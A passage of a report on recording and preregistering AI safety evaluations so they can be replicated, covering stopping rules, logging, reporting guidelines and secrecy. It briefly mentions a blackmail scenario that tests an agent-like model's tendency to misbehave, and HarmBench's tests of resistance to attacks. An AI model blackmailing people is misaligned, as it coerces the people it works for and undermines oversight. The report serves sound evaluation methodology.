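The team should write down the intended change, the margin and the analysis before it sees any scores. A plan for the invented replication could be short:

- Change. Add the sentence about the user's profession to the system prompt and change nothing else.
- Runs. Collect five responses to each of 300 requests with and without the sentence, alternating between the two conditions, and repeat both at a top-p of 0.95.
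- Outcome. Report the share of responses that the grader marks as harmful, with truncated responses in their own category.
- Analysis. Compare the conditions request by request and give a 95% interval.
- Margin. Treat a difference as unimportant only if its 90% interval lies within ±5 points.
- Stopping. Stop after 1,500 responses per condition, whatever the result.
- Baseline check. If the baseline differs from the regraded original by more than 3 points, look for missing differences before making the changed run.

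Each line of the record fixes a choice that the team could otherwise make after seeing which option gives the more interesting answer. One such choice is how to define the outcome. Larsen counted partial help in three ways, and the choice could more than double the share of unstable requests. A team that tries all three definitions and reports the one with a significant effect will get false positives more than 5% of the time.

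The stopping rule matters for the same reason. Suppose a change has no effect, and the team checks for significance after every 300 responses per condition, up to 1,500, stopping as soon as the test is positive. With five checks, the team will get a false positive about 14% of the time.

A team replicating an evaluation already knows what score to expect, so it will search its code for bugs if the first run misses that score, but probably won't if the run matches it. The team can commit in its plan to specific checks, such as reading 50 transcripts and comparing the token counts, whether or not the scores match.

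The International Network describes preregistration as best practice and defines it more strictly than many researchers would. Under its definition, evaluators document, review and approve both the experiments and a draft of the results report before they start to set up the model they will test. A team that fills in a blank version of the record while drafting the report will notice which values its software doesn't save while it can still fix this.

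The Network also recommends keeping the items used for adjusting prompts and settings separate from the items reported, and calls mixing the two one of the most common and consequential mistakes in eliciting a model's abilities. It suggests two to five items for first experiments, then roughly 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. These proportions suit a team looking for a model's best performance. A replicating team has little to tune, and tuning on 70% of the 300 requests would leave only 90 for the final score and make the interval much wider. It would do better to debug its set-up on a few extra requests of its own, then run the original 300.

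Replications often turn up differences that nobody expected. The team can investigate anything as long as it reports that work separately from the planned comparison and records when and why it departed from the plan. Gringras's planned generation caps differed by mistake from the caps used in the runs, but the paper gives both, so readers can take the difference into account.

### Current guidance

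Several bodies have published recommendations on what to record. These overlap a good deal in content and differ more in their status and in the evaluations they cover.

The 2025 guidelines of Baltes and colleagues, last revised in June 2026, are for research on software engineering. They use "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and which items are required depends on the type of study. Three of the eight guidelines cover documentation. Researchers are expected to report the model's version, configuration and any customisation, describe the prompts and the system around the model, and publish session traces, which are logs of the interactions and of what the software did. The guidelines also specify whether each item belongs in the paper or may go in the supplementary material, and include a checklist for authors and reviewers modelled on the one medical journals use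 for clinical trials.

Baltes and colleagues contrast their rule on prompts with guidelines by Navarro and colleagues for research on human–computer interaction. Navarro and colleagues cite authors' limited time and space, and argue for disclosing prompts selectively, according to how central each one is to the paper's claims. Selective disclosure is sensible for readers who want to understand a study, but it serves replicating teams poorly because authors can't know in advance which prompt will matter. The July 2026 blackmail experiment tested the effect of a single unremarkable sentence, which would have been impossible without the full prompt.

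NIST's AI 800-2 is a voluntary guide to automated benchmark evaluations. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. NIST released it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026, took comments until 31 March, and seems not to have published a final version since. The International Network's guidance, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced in July, still linked to the January draft. In November the NIST centre responsible for the draft asked for comments on a different document, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

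The NIST draft has a limited scope for safety evaluations. Its introduction, as quoted by researchers at Princeton in a comment to NIST, describes a focus on measuring capabilities but notes that many of the practices also apply to other properties of models. The researchers urged NIST to widen that scope. The International Network's guidance, which builds on the draft, leaves out tests of safeguards, agents and how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, although it notes that many of its practices suit agents too. Anthropic's blackmail scenario tests an agent-like model's tendency to misbehave, and HarmBench tests resistance to attacks, so both fall outside that guidance. A team replicating either one can still use the list of things to record, since a temperature or a grader's prompt works the same way in these tests as in the ones the guidance covers.

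The Network tells evaluators to keep full logs, including the inputs, the outputs and the grader's own logs, not just summary scores. Evaluators should also record the model version, provider, code commit and protocol settings. The Network recommends labelling each log with its purpose, so that nobody later mistakes a debugging run for the final one.

Evaluation frameworks record part of the configuration automatically. Inspect writes a log file for each run, with the messages, output and score for every item and the settings the team passed to the model. This is a strong reason to use one, but the log can include only information that reaches the framework. If a team leaves top-p unset, the log won't show which value a hosted service applied. It also won't show that a host compressed the weights, or that an engine added a start token after it received the prompt. A trial run on two or three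 items shows which rows of the record the log fills in, and the team can fill in the rest by hand.

### Cost and secrecy

Storing the outputs of a test like the invented one costs little, because 1,500 responses of at most 512 tokens come to about 3 megabytes of text per run. Agents produce far more text. If each run involves a million tokens, or roughly 4 megabytes, 60,000 runs take up about 240 gigabytes. Staff time probably costs more than storage, because someone has to look up the defaults, fill in the table and check the outputs for private information before publishing them.

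The International Network acknowledges that independent evaluators may lack the resources for everything on its list, but it does not say which items they should put first. A reasonable rule is to start with what nobody can recover later. A hosted model's responses, the grader's verdicts, the date and the system fingerprint can be captured only at the time of the run. Package versions and the rendered prompt are less urgent if the team has saved the exact code and a copy of the software container, since anyone can regenerate them from those.

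Developers and evaluators also withhold details on purpose, sometimes for good reasons. The most common is to keep test items out of training data, since a model that has already seen the questions will score higher than it should. The International Network suggests keeping questions or answers private to prevent this. Scale AI gives the same reason for holding back the data in DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with NIST's centre. Scale's head of policy says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models overfit to widely distributed tests. Baltes and colleagues allow exceptions to full disclosure of prompts for privacy, anonymity and confidentiality. In safety evaluations, another reason is that the raw outputs of a test with harmful requests may contain working instructions.

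These reasons usually apply to one or two rows of the record, and a team can publish the rest. For example, a team that keeps its test items secret can still publish the temperature, cap and engine version. It can often publish the sensitive rows in a reduced form. A hash of the item file lets a government institute with access to the items confirm later that it has the same set, and a list of verdicts by item number allows a paired comparison without revealing the responses.

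Commercial secrecy is harder to work around. If a company won't disclose its system prompt or how it serves a model, the replicating team is left with an "unknown" that searching the code can't resolve. An outside team can test only the public service as it stands on the day. A claim that a model is safe in its developer's own configuration can't be checked until the company runs the replication itself or gives an independent evaluator access to that configuration.
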